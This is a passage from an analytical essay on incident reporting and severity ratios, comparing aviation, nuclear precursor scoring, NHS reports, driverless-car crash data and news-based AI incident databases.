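A rise in reports doesn't always mean that reporting has improved. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* (2023) quotes NASA's favourable view of that year's increase, which the agency put at 52% over 2020. But 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, when airlines cancelled much of their flying and reports fell to 65,656 from 107,879 the year before. Much of the increase could reflect the return of flights. Separating better reporting from more flying would require dividing the reports by the number of flights, and separating either from more dangerous flying would also require the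 capture rate.

### Whether airlines with more incidents had more deaths

Even if every incident reached a database, it would remain unclear whether passengers could use an airline's incident rate to judge how dangerous it was. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this for major American airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000).

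Barnett and Wang measured an airline's risk as the probability that a passenger who picks one of its flights at random will die on it. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. The risk is the sum of these values divided by the airline's number of flights. They then calculated the correlation between this risk and each airline's rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures between January 1990 and March 1996. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

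| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so the airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of death. Serious accidents were a worse guide to deaths than minor incidents were, though the common-cause hypothesis might lead us to expect the opposite.

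Fatal crashes are so rare that the death risks are mostly noise, and they don't show that incidents make an airline safer. The large established airlines had only 15 accidents with passenger deaths between 1987 and 1996. USAir had the worst record, with a death risk about five times that of its rivals. But Barnett and Wang calculate that even if all these airlines were equally safe, there would be an 11% chance of one of them faring as badly as USAir did. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of its rivals'. If the airlines hardly differed in safety, no count of incidents could have predicted which would have the next crash.

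The correlations are also weak for such a small group. With ten airlines, for example, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.34 about a third of the time. Yorio and Moore could find a modest link between minor events and deaths in mining partly because their data included 668 mine-years with a death.

Barnett and Wang also cite evidence from the industry as a whole. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the rate at which major American airlines reported incidents and accidents doubled, while a passenger's risk of death fell by two-thirds. Some of the doubling may have come from better reporting, but an analyst who applied a fixed severity ratio to the incident count would still have predicted twice as many deaths per flight, six times the actual number.

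Barnett and Wang still think that safety professionals must learn what they can from every non-fatal event, but they object to using the number of events to measure an airline's safety. The United crew's near miss in 1974 would have added one to such a count, and nobody could have learned anything about the approach to Dulles from that number.

### Whether near misses on railways had the same causes as accidents

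Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested the common-cause hypothesis more directly in a 2004 paper, *Accident Versus Near Miss Causation*. They compared the causes of British railway incidents that ended in injury or death, in damage, or in a near miss. Only three of the 21 types of cause made up significantly different proportions of the three groups, which they considered qualified support for the hypothesis. They also describe a comparison at a single British railway company in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005).

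Three differences out of 21 isn't many, since about one would turn up by chance at the usual significance threshold. But tests based on few accidents can miss real differences. The result makes large differences unlikely for most types of cause, though the tests could have missed small ones.

The same group later studied Dutch trains that had passed a red signal. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in the accidents as in the near misses. One would expect this for red-signal incidents, because a driver who misreads a signal makes the same mistake whether or not another train is on the line ahead, and has no control over where that train is.

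The railway studies are compatible with Barnett and Wang. An airline's incident total mixes turbulence, burst tyres and near collisions. Even if each of these shares its causes with the accidents it can lead to, the total depends mostly on whichever is most common. The Dutch study held the type of hazard constant, much as Bellamy recommends for occupational accidents.

### How the nuclear regulator scores an event

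NASA's analysts rely mainly on judgement to decide which reports matter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead calculates how close an event came to damaging a reactor's core. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). An expert review had recommended the programme the year before.

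The process begins with the reports that plant operators must file about certain events. NRC staff first screen out reports of events that clearly posed little risk. In 2024, they received 165 reports and screened out 141, leaving 24 for analysis (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

An analyst then uses a computer model of the plant where the event happened. The model lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core and gives each failure a probability. The analyst marks the equipment that failed in the event as failed. Everything else keeps its usual chance of failing, even if it worked during the event, because the aim is to find out how much the plant was relying on it.

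The model then gives a probability of core damage. For an event that disturbed the plant, such as the loss of outside electricity, this is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would end in core damage. If equipment was out of order for a time without any disturbance, the analyst calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage. The NRC uses the two measures to rank events, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

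Finally, the NRC generally treats an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. Significant precursors are very rare. An older NRC annual report counted 138 precursors over a decade and dated the last significant one to 2002, when inspectors found several faults at once at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

A simplified example shows why the score can differ so much between events that look alike. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and if both fail, the staff have a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the core is damaged. The probability of core damage is then 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000. Now suppose that one generator was out of service for maintenance when the power failed. Only the other generator has to fail,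 so the probability is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. In both cases the remaining equipment works and nobody gets hurt. An accident log would record two identical near misses, but core damage was fifty times more likely in the second, and only the second would count as significant.

The scores also make it possible to compare one grave event with many slight ones. Take one event that scores 1 in 1,000 and fifty that score 1 in 100,000 each. Adding up the probabilities gives the number of core-damage accidents to expect if the same set of events happened again:

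- one event at 1 in 1,000: 0.001
- fifty events at 1 in 100,000: 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005

The single event carries twice as much risk as the other fifty together. An organisation with time for only one thorough investigation should probably investigate that event, although anyone going by the number of reports would choose the fifty. The exception is when the fifty share a cause that is cheap to fix. If one faulty switch caused all of them, replacing it might remove half as much risk as fixing the cause of the serious event, for far less money.

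Scoring a real event takes a lot of work. On 5 October 2024, a relief valve at Unit 1 of the South Texas Project failed to open when operators used the control room switch. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2025) scored the event at 3 in a million, just above the threshold for a precursor. The completed analysis is dated 29 May 2025, almost eight months after the event.

A score's accuracy also depends on the model used to calculate it. The calculation above assumes the two generators fail independently, but bad fuel could stop both. If a shared cause like this stops both in one of every 500 power failures, the 1 in 25,000 becomes about 1 in 4,000. And if the model leaves out a route to core damage, an event that goes most of the way along that route may get a low score or fail the initial screening. The NRC knows a great deal about how reactors can fail, which limits this problem but doesn't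 eliminate it.

### What hospitals collect and what they miss

The National Health Service in England opened its National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. By about 2020 the system was receiving more than two million reports a year, over fifteen times as many as NASA receives now. Roughly 70% of the reports involved no harm to the patient, about 25% involved low harm, and well under 1% involved severe harm or death. The system therefore received more than a hundred reports of less serious events for each report of severe harm or death.

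This is not the severity ratio in hospitals, because staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. Sari and colleagues showed this in a 2007 *BMJ* study of one large English hospital. They searched the records of 1,006 admissions for incidents that harmed or could have harmed the patient, and compared these with the reports that staff had filed about the same admissions.

Of the 324 incidents found, 270 appeared only in the patient records, 21 only in the reporting system, and 33 in both. So staff had reported 54 incidents, or 17%.

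Even 17% is probably too high, because some incidents will appear in neither source. Staff had reported 33 of the 303 incidents in the patient records, or 11%. If they were equally likely to report incidents missing from the records, their 54 reports represent 11% of all incidents, which makes the total about 500 rather than 324. If staff who write incidents in the notes are also more likely to report them, the true total is higher still.

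In the study, the reporting system picked up only six (5%) of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient. Staff seem to have reported harmful incidents less often than harmless ones, the opposite of what one would expect, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts incidents and the other counts admissions. A possible explanation is that staff recognise a fall or a wrong dose as an incident but think of an infection after surgery as a complication. If this pattern holds elsewhere, hospital records will overstate the number of minor incidents for each harmful one, while news-based databases will understate it because they tend to miss minor events.

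These gaps make reporting rates a poor way to compare hospitals. A hospital with twice as many reports as its neighbour may be twice as dangerous, or its nurses may no longer expect to be punished for admitting mistakes. If managers treat a high count as a failing, staff can improve the figures by reporting less. NHS bodies have therefore often treated a high number of reports, particularly of harmless events, as a sign of openness. That is reasonable, but it gives hospitals a reason to collect reports whether or not anyone acts on them.

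Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals collect too many incident reports and learn too little from them. Health services had borrowed aviation's reporting forms and databases but paid much less attention to the investigations that make the reports useful. They encouraged staff to report everything and judged success by how many reports they received. Macrae wanted them to use reports mainly to find new or poorly understood risks, then focus on investigating those risks and changing how people work.

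The arithmetic supports him. Just reading two million reports, at half an hour each, would take a million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 500 people.

The main argument against collecting less is that nobody knows in advance which report will matter. A nurse told to report only important events may leave out the one that reveals a new fault in an infusion pump. NASA deals with this by accepting reports about anything, reading all of them briefly and studying a few closely. Macrae's criticism applies mainly to systems that lack the close study. A hospital that collects many reports of routine falls but has nobody to investigate an unusual report about a pump learns little from either.

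England has since changed how hospitals choose what to investigate. Under the previous rules, whether an event needed a full investigation depended largely on how severe the harm was. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England published in 2022, tells hospitals to put their effort where they can learn the most. If a hospital has already investigated several similar falls and knows why they happen, it can spend its time preventing them instead of investigating another one. Hospitals must still investigate some events, including deaths that were probably due to problems in care.

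This gives hospitals a better chance of learning from a near miss that a threshold based on harm might have excluded. It also gives them more discretion, which they could use to avoid looking closely at something embarrassing. The NRC's thresholds are harder to get around, but they rely on a risk model, and no hospital has one that can calculate how close a patient came to dying.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

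Whether AI developers could do the same depends on what made these systems work. Safety researchers have proposed versions of the aviation system for AI, but NASA and the NRC have advantages that AI developers and regulators only partly share.

Known exposure is the easiest to obtain. Airlines count their departures, and the NRC knows how many reactors are running. AI companies can count the conversations on their own services, but outsiders usually have to rely on what the companies publish, as Mengesha and colleagues did. The pharmacy chain would also have to classify conversations by subject to count only those about doses.

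Analysts can feasibly model the path from an incident to an accident for AI systems with a narrow purpose. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The customer follows the advice half the time, the pharmacist at the counter misses the mistake one time in ten, and a dose that size causes serious injury one time in five. The event scores 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 100. If the customer can order the medicine online without speaking to a pharmacist, the score is 1 in 10. The pharmacy could roughly estimate these probabilities from its own records, and even rough estimates would be enough to rank the online orders first.

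For a general-purpose chatbot, the same exercise would have to cover medicine, law, software, relationships and everything else people ask about. Reactors also change slowly, so the NRC can use decades of data on how often valves and generators fail. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, and the new model may fail at a different rate or in different ways. AI therefore currently meets this condition only for particular uses.

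AI differs most from aviation in its lack of identifiable reporters. Pilots are trained to recognise mistakes, value immunity because they have a licence to lose, and can be phoned by NASA's analysts. A customer who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot may not know that it is wrong, and has no penalty to avoid by reporting it. Employees of AI companies are more like pilots, since they can often recognise a failure and may fear for their jobs if they report it outside the company, but they miss many of the failures that happen to customers.

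If an AI company keeps a record of the conversation, an investigator can read exactly what the chatbot told the customer, whereas NASA usually has only the pilot's recollection.

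## Compulsory crash reports for driverless cars

Driverless cars meet more of these conditions than chatbots do. Their exposure is easy to measure in miles. Their sensors pick up bumps that a passenger might not notice, and the law requires the operating company to report crashes, so the record doesn't depend on a customer recognising a failure. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes them as the one area of AI where regulators can generally count both the harms and the opportunities for harm. A severity ratio should therefore be more feasible to measure for driverless cars than for other kinds of AI.

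### What companies must report

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to file a form for every crash that causes death, injury or any property damage (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). The companies must file the form within ten days and report once a year how many miles their cars drove autonomously (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026).

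The federal rule is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA issued the first version in 2021, and the current one has been in force since 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment, a tow, a trip to hospital, or certain property damage. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), companies now have five days to report a death instead of one, and no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported.

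The federal order covers crashes but not miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and other companies don't, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by insurers.)

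California's mileage reports also seem to leave out many miles. Abraham and colleagues counted 23.4 million miles across all companies between December 2020 and November 2024, with a monthly peak of 1.05 million in August 2023. But Waymo reports that its driverless cars drove about 18.5 million miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 alone, an average of 1.5 million a month. The state reports come from companies testing their cars, so they probably omit much of Waymo's paid service. Santoro's description therefore fits one company well and the rest of the industry only in part.

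### Which minor crashes disappeared in 2025

Before June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about any property damage, however slight. Teoh and colleagues found a report of a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

The new rule sets a threshold of $1,000 for crashes that cause only property damage. Below that, a company must still report a crash if it involved a single vehicle or if the driverless car struck another vehicle or object, as Waymo (2025) explains in the release notes to its safety data. For example, a company must report a $300 scratch if its robotaxi rolls into the car in front at a traffic light, but not if the car behind rolls into the robotaxi.

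This makes sense for a regulator looking for defects, because the robotaxi is more likely to be at fault when it hits something than when it is hit. But no set of human crash records has the same asymmetry, so Waymo has stopped comparing its overall crash rate with human drivers'.

The change could remove a large share of the records. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS studied the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when the old rule applied. Merging duplicates reduced the 1,692 records to 977. They then dropped crashes off public roads, crashes with the automation switched off, events that weren't crashes and two reports with too little detail, which left 736 crashes. In 528 of these (72%), the automated car did not strike anything and the damage was too slight for a reasonable person to have called the police. Some of the 528 would still have to be reported under the new rule, since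 some involved pedestrians and a light knock can break an expensive sensor. Still, anyone who calculates a ratio from records on both sides of June 2025 should expect it to fall, even if the cars drive exactly as before.

### The ratio in the federal reports

Because the old rule covered even scratches, the 736 crashes give an unusually full view of the bottom of the triangle. They involve several companies, and many happened with a human supervisor behind the wheel.

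| Worst injury in the crash | Crashes | For each serious crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 641 | 107 |
| Minor or moderate | 69 | 11.5 |
| Unknown, but not fatal | 20 | 3.3 |
| Serious | 6 | 1 |
| Fatal | 0 | – |

The result, roughly 107-12-1, is similar in shape to Heinrich's 300-29-1. That is probably a coincidence, because the ratio depends heavily on which records are counted. There were 730 lesser crashes and six serious ones, or about 122 to 1. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 159 of the 736 crashes to the police, including all six serious ones. Counting only those lowers the ratio to about 26 to 1.

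The ratio also differs between companies. Waymo's cars had 372 crashes with nobody at the wheel, two of them serious, or 185 minor crashes for each serious one. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, had 112 such crashes, also with two serious ones, or 55 minor crashes for each serious one. With only two serious crashes per company, the whole difference could be due to chance.

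Most of the minor reports contain little information about how the AI fails. The automated car was stationary in 429 of the 736 crashes, and Teoh and colleagues thought it was or might have been the main contributor in only 77. Reports of the other crashes mostly show how people drive around robotaxis. The new federal threshold may therefore make the records a better source of warnings, even though it makes them useless for comparing overall crash rates.

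### Comparing the ratio with human drivers

The latest figures on Waymo's safety data hub cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. They compare Waymo's crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The hub gives percentages and differences, from which one can work out approximate counts:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
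|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo avoided a larger share of serious injury crashes than of injury crashes overall. Only 5% of the serious ones remain, compared with 18% of all injury crashes. Its severity ratio is therefore 60 less-serious injury crashes for each serious one (180 to 3), while the human ratio is about 17 to one (966 to 58).

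Teoh and colleagues found the same tendency among less severe crashes, in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Counting only crashes that people would report to the police, Waymo had 63% fewer crashes without injury than human drivers and 81% fewer with injury. That is 3.1 crashes without injury for each injury crash, compared with 1.6 for human drivers. According to the federal estimates that Waymo cites, about a third of injury crashes and at least 60% of damage-only crashes are not reported to the police, so the true human ratio is higher than 1.6. Teoh and colleagues tried to allow for this by leaving out the Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported, so the comparison depends on their judgement of what people report.

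The ratio seems to have changed because the mix of crashes has changed. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, while Waymo had 88. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the human injury crashes and almost half of Waymo's.

A robotaxi can avoid running a red light more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind by a distracted driver. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Crashes from behind also tend to be milder. In the federal reports, 20% of front-to-rear crashes seemed serious enough to report to the police, compared with 72% of crashes where one car hit the side of another.

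Empty cars may also explain part of the drop in injury crashes. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo argues that this can't explain much of the drop, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes.

Even for the same task on the same streets, the severity ratio from human drivers would have predicted Waymo's serious crashes poorly. An analyst who applied the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, but there were three.

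### How uncertain the top of the ladder is

Three crashes are very few to base a ratio on. If the same cars drove the same distance again, they might well have one serious crash or seven. The standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. This puts the reduction in serious crashes between 85% and 99%, and the ratio of lesser to serious injury crashes between about 20 to 1 and 290 to 1.

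The human ratio of 17 lies just outside that range. If Waymo's injury crashes were as likely to be serious as human drivers' are, the chance of seeing three or fewer serious ones would be less than 1%. The difference is therefore probably real, provided the two sets of counts are comparable.

There are reasons to doubt that. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two more crashes turned out to be serious, its ratio would fall from 60 to 36. For human drivers, Waymo raises the number of injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, but doesn't adjust the number of serious crashes. Without the adjustment, the human ratio would be about 11 instead of 17.

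The estimate has also changed between editions. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million. The reduction for injury crashes was 82% both times. On these rounded figures, Waymo's ratio of injury crashes to serious crashes was a little over twice the human ratio at 170 million miles, three times at 220 million and about three and a half times at 271 million. Almost all of that change comes from a handful of serious crashes.

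There is no ratio to calculate for deaths. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports to the end of 2024, but human drivers in the same areas were in about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have no fatal crashes in 50 million miles about a third of the time. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts have reservations about the data because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The ratio could change again as the cars move to faster roads.

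### News records compared with California's

California's compulsory reports also let researchers check what a database built from news reports misses. Abraham and colleagues compared the timing of 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the press, with that of the state's collision reports. The team included Sean McGregor, who wrote the 2020 paper describing the database, so it had no obvious reason to make the database look bad.

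California received 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 incidents in the database had been Californian crashes, there would have been fewer than one for every ten reports the state received. Over a period the paper gives as 85 months, the database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the state had between 0 and 22 collisions.

The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Press coverage can lag behind a crash, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199 and not statistically significant. With 85 months of data, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.33, so the data rule out a close relationship but not a modest one.

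They then sorted each month in each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the number of events and whether that number was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%. Given how often each series was in each phase, chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve:

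kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the news records were almost no help in identifying the phase in the state's records.

However, the method made a good result impossible. The database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were assigned to a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The state series was never in that phase, so those months could not match. Even if the other 39 had all matched, kappa would have been only 0.40. Of those 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. Kappa for those months alone is roughly 0.15, assuming the state's phases were as common in them as overall. That is still poor, but the rule for empty months explains some of the overall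 disagreement.

The two series also cover different things. The 75 incidents include Tesla crashes in which a human driver was supposed to be supervising, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, and an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. None of these belongs in California's reports on autonomous test cars. Abraham and colleagues did not exclude Teslas and focus on California until later in the paper, when they interpreted the reports. A fairer test would have applied the same filter before calculating the correlation and kappa.

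The paper's description of its data also contains errors. It gives the overlap as 85 months, but the dates it states, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. It reports a minimum of zero collisions a month in the state series, but also states that there was at least one every month from January 2019. Including 11 months of 2018 could explain both the longer period and the zero, but a month with no collisions should then have been placed in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, and none was.

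Even so, the news records do not look like a good substitute, because they can miss a large fall in crashes. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AI Incident Database averaged more incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though not significantly more. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage.

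The paper's estimate of risk per mile is less convincing. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database had 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles reported to California. The rate fell slightly over time, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone, and those miles seem to leave out much of Waymo's driving in 2024. Including the missing miles might make the rate fall faster, but the incidents and miles would still cover different places.

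Abraham and colleagues could not get a usable severity scale from the news records either. The severity field they used rates 33 of the 75 incidents as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe, although the 75 include fatal crashes. They suspect the field measures regulatory or social impact instead of physical harm.

They had more success when they read the reports. Using only the database and their knowledge of the industry, they picked out Waymo's first reported crash in California in 2016, the spread of Cruise's cars in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. The last two roughly matched the start and end of the riskiest period in the state's data. But they already knew the history of both companies, so it's unclear whether experts could do the same for a technology whose history they don't yet know.

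## AI incident databases built from news reports

Outside the driverless car industry, few companies have to report AI failures to a body that publishes the reports. Most public records of AI failures therefore come from the news. Researchers mainly use three collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository.

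### How the three collections work

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles. Human editors check each report and either add it to an existing incident or open a new one. An incident must be an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read one, so the contents depend heavily on what a small group reads. The database has since grown to 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the home page of a project that classifies the database's contents.

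The OECD monitor is largely automatic. A commercial service called Event Registry scans the world's news and groups articles about the same event, as Ledford (2025) explains in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* A language model then sorts the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database has.

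Some of those entries are duplicates. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a death, the resulting lawsuit and its settlement may become three incidents. Mengesha and colleagues narrowed 77 matches there to the three individual cases of chatbots and self-harm they found for 2025. Duplicates probably make serious incidents look more common relative to minor ones, because newspapers may follow a death for years but rarely return to a trivial error.

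In the AIAAIC repository, human experts label who was harmed and the type of harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) reports that one incident can have several severity ratings, one for each combination of affected group and type of harm. An analyst who counts ratings as incidents will therefore count some incidents more than once.

The three collections also overlap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled them, merged records that shared an article or a database number, and used a language model to decide which other records described the same incident. It counted lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original event. It kept records separate when a match was uncertain, because wrongly merging two incidents loses one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This left 1,901 incidents, about a fifth of the OECD monitor's own count. The paper also excluded hazards and events without harm, so duplicates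 explain only part of the difference.

The relative sizes of the collections vary by subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. That is 24 OECD entries for each one in the AI Incident Database, compared with ten across all subjects. A capture rate measured for one kind of harm may therefore be badly wrong for another.

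### Incidents, issues and variants

By late 2022, the AI Incident Database had more than 300 incidents and a backlog of submissions that didn't meet its entry rules. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, give the example of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. None identified a particular Palestinian whom the system had misidentified, so the editors had no event to record, but rejecting the reports would have meant losing a warning.

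McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category for such cases, modelled on the way security researchers list a flaw in software separately from the break-ins it allows. They also proposed a way to group repeated failures. The pharmacy chain's chatbot could produce all three kinds of record:

- An *incident* is an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. The chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms and recommends a dangerous dose for a child.
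- An *issue* is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A tester discovers the confusion before any parent has asked about a dose.
- A *variant* is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. A second family gets a wrong dose for the same reason.

The editors introduced variants because they had too little time. Each new incident takes an editor's time and creates work for the people who classify it. If someone reported every mistake by a checkpoint camera, or every repeated error by a popular text or image generator, processing the reports by hand would quickly become impossible. A variant needs much less work, and people can still cite it because it gets its own number under the original incident.

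This is a sensible way to run a small database, but it makes the number of incidents closer to a count of different failures than of how often they happen. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives 400 customers the same wrong closing time, an editor who follows the rule will record one incident with up to 399 variants. Adding the variants back would give the true count only if people reported them all, and few people will report an error that has already been reported hundreds of times.

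Editors also need to know what caused a failure before they can call it a variant. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note that reports of self-driving crashes often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that matches new reports to existing incidents. The software could save editors time, but it can't supply details that the reports leave out.

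### How severe the recorded incidents are

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the harm in every incident in the AI Incident Database, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*).

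*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of 1,498 incidents from the tracker, each with 30 severity ratings. Each of ten types of harm, such as physical injury and loss of privacy, has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. An analyst who takes the highest of the 30 ratings will find at least as many serious incidents as one who looks only at direct harm, and probably more. Mylius also warns that the levels aren't equivalent across types, so a 4 for privacy need not be as bad as a 4 for physical injury.

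An older set of human ratings gives a simpler distribution. Two annotators from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology independently rated each of about 100 incidents, and AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists the results:

| Overall severity | Incidents | For each severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 46 | 7.7 |
| Minor | 19 | 3.2 |
| Moderate | 12 | 2 |
| Severe | 6 | 1 |
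| Unclear | 16 | 2.7 |

There were 65 negligible or minor incidents and six severe ones, a recorded ratio of about 11 to 1. Counting moderate incidents as serious would reduce it to 3.6 to 1. Sorting by deaths instead gives 92 incidents with no known deaths and eight with at least one, or 11.5 to 1.

The "severe" rating covers incidents that almost killed someone as well as those that did, so some of the six severe incidents may be near misses. Eight incidents were fatal, but only six were rated severe. Even if the one incident missing from the severity counts had the highest rating, "critical", the annotators must have rated at least one fatal incident below severe or as unclear.

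The annotators identified only 15 near misses, compared with 41 incidents that caused harm and 44 that were unclear. Even if all 44 unclear incidents were near misses, there would be 1.4 for each harmful incident. Heinrich estimated ten accidents without injury for each one with an injury, but his figure was for ordinary workplaces, where the person who nearly got hurt can at least see the near miss.

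The sample is also out of date. Its most common applications were decision support, self-driving cars, recommendation engines and image recognition. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*. A ratio calculated from the older incidents may not apply to a database with so many deepfakes and scams.

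Using the language model's ratings would bring the sample up to date but add other errors. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of the model's severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's. Such errors don't cancel out in a ratio. Suppose 900 incidents are minor and 100 are serious, and the model misclassifies a tenth of each group. It will overrate 90 minor incidents and underrate only 10 serious ones. The counts will then be 820 minor and 180 serious, and the ratio will fall from 9 to 1 to 4.6 to 1.

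The MIT project now reports that its model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes tests of eight models using the share of exact matches and weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Weighted kappa is reasonable for judging a model overall, but a severity ratio depends on whether each incident falls above or below one threshold. A model that often gives a 4 where people give a 3 could score well on weighted kappa and still greatly overstate the number of serious incidents.

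### Which failures reach the news

Even if every incident were rated correctly, a database would give only the ratio of minor to serious incidents among those it recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a failure has to pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record of it and tell someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition.

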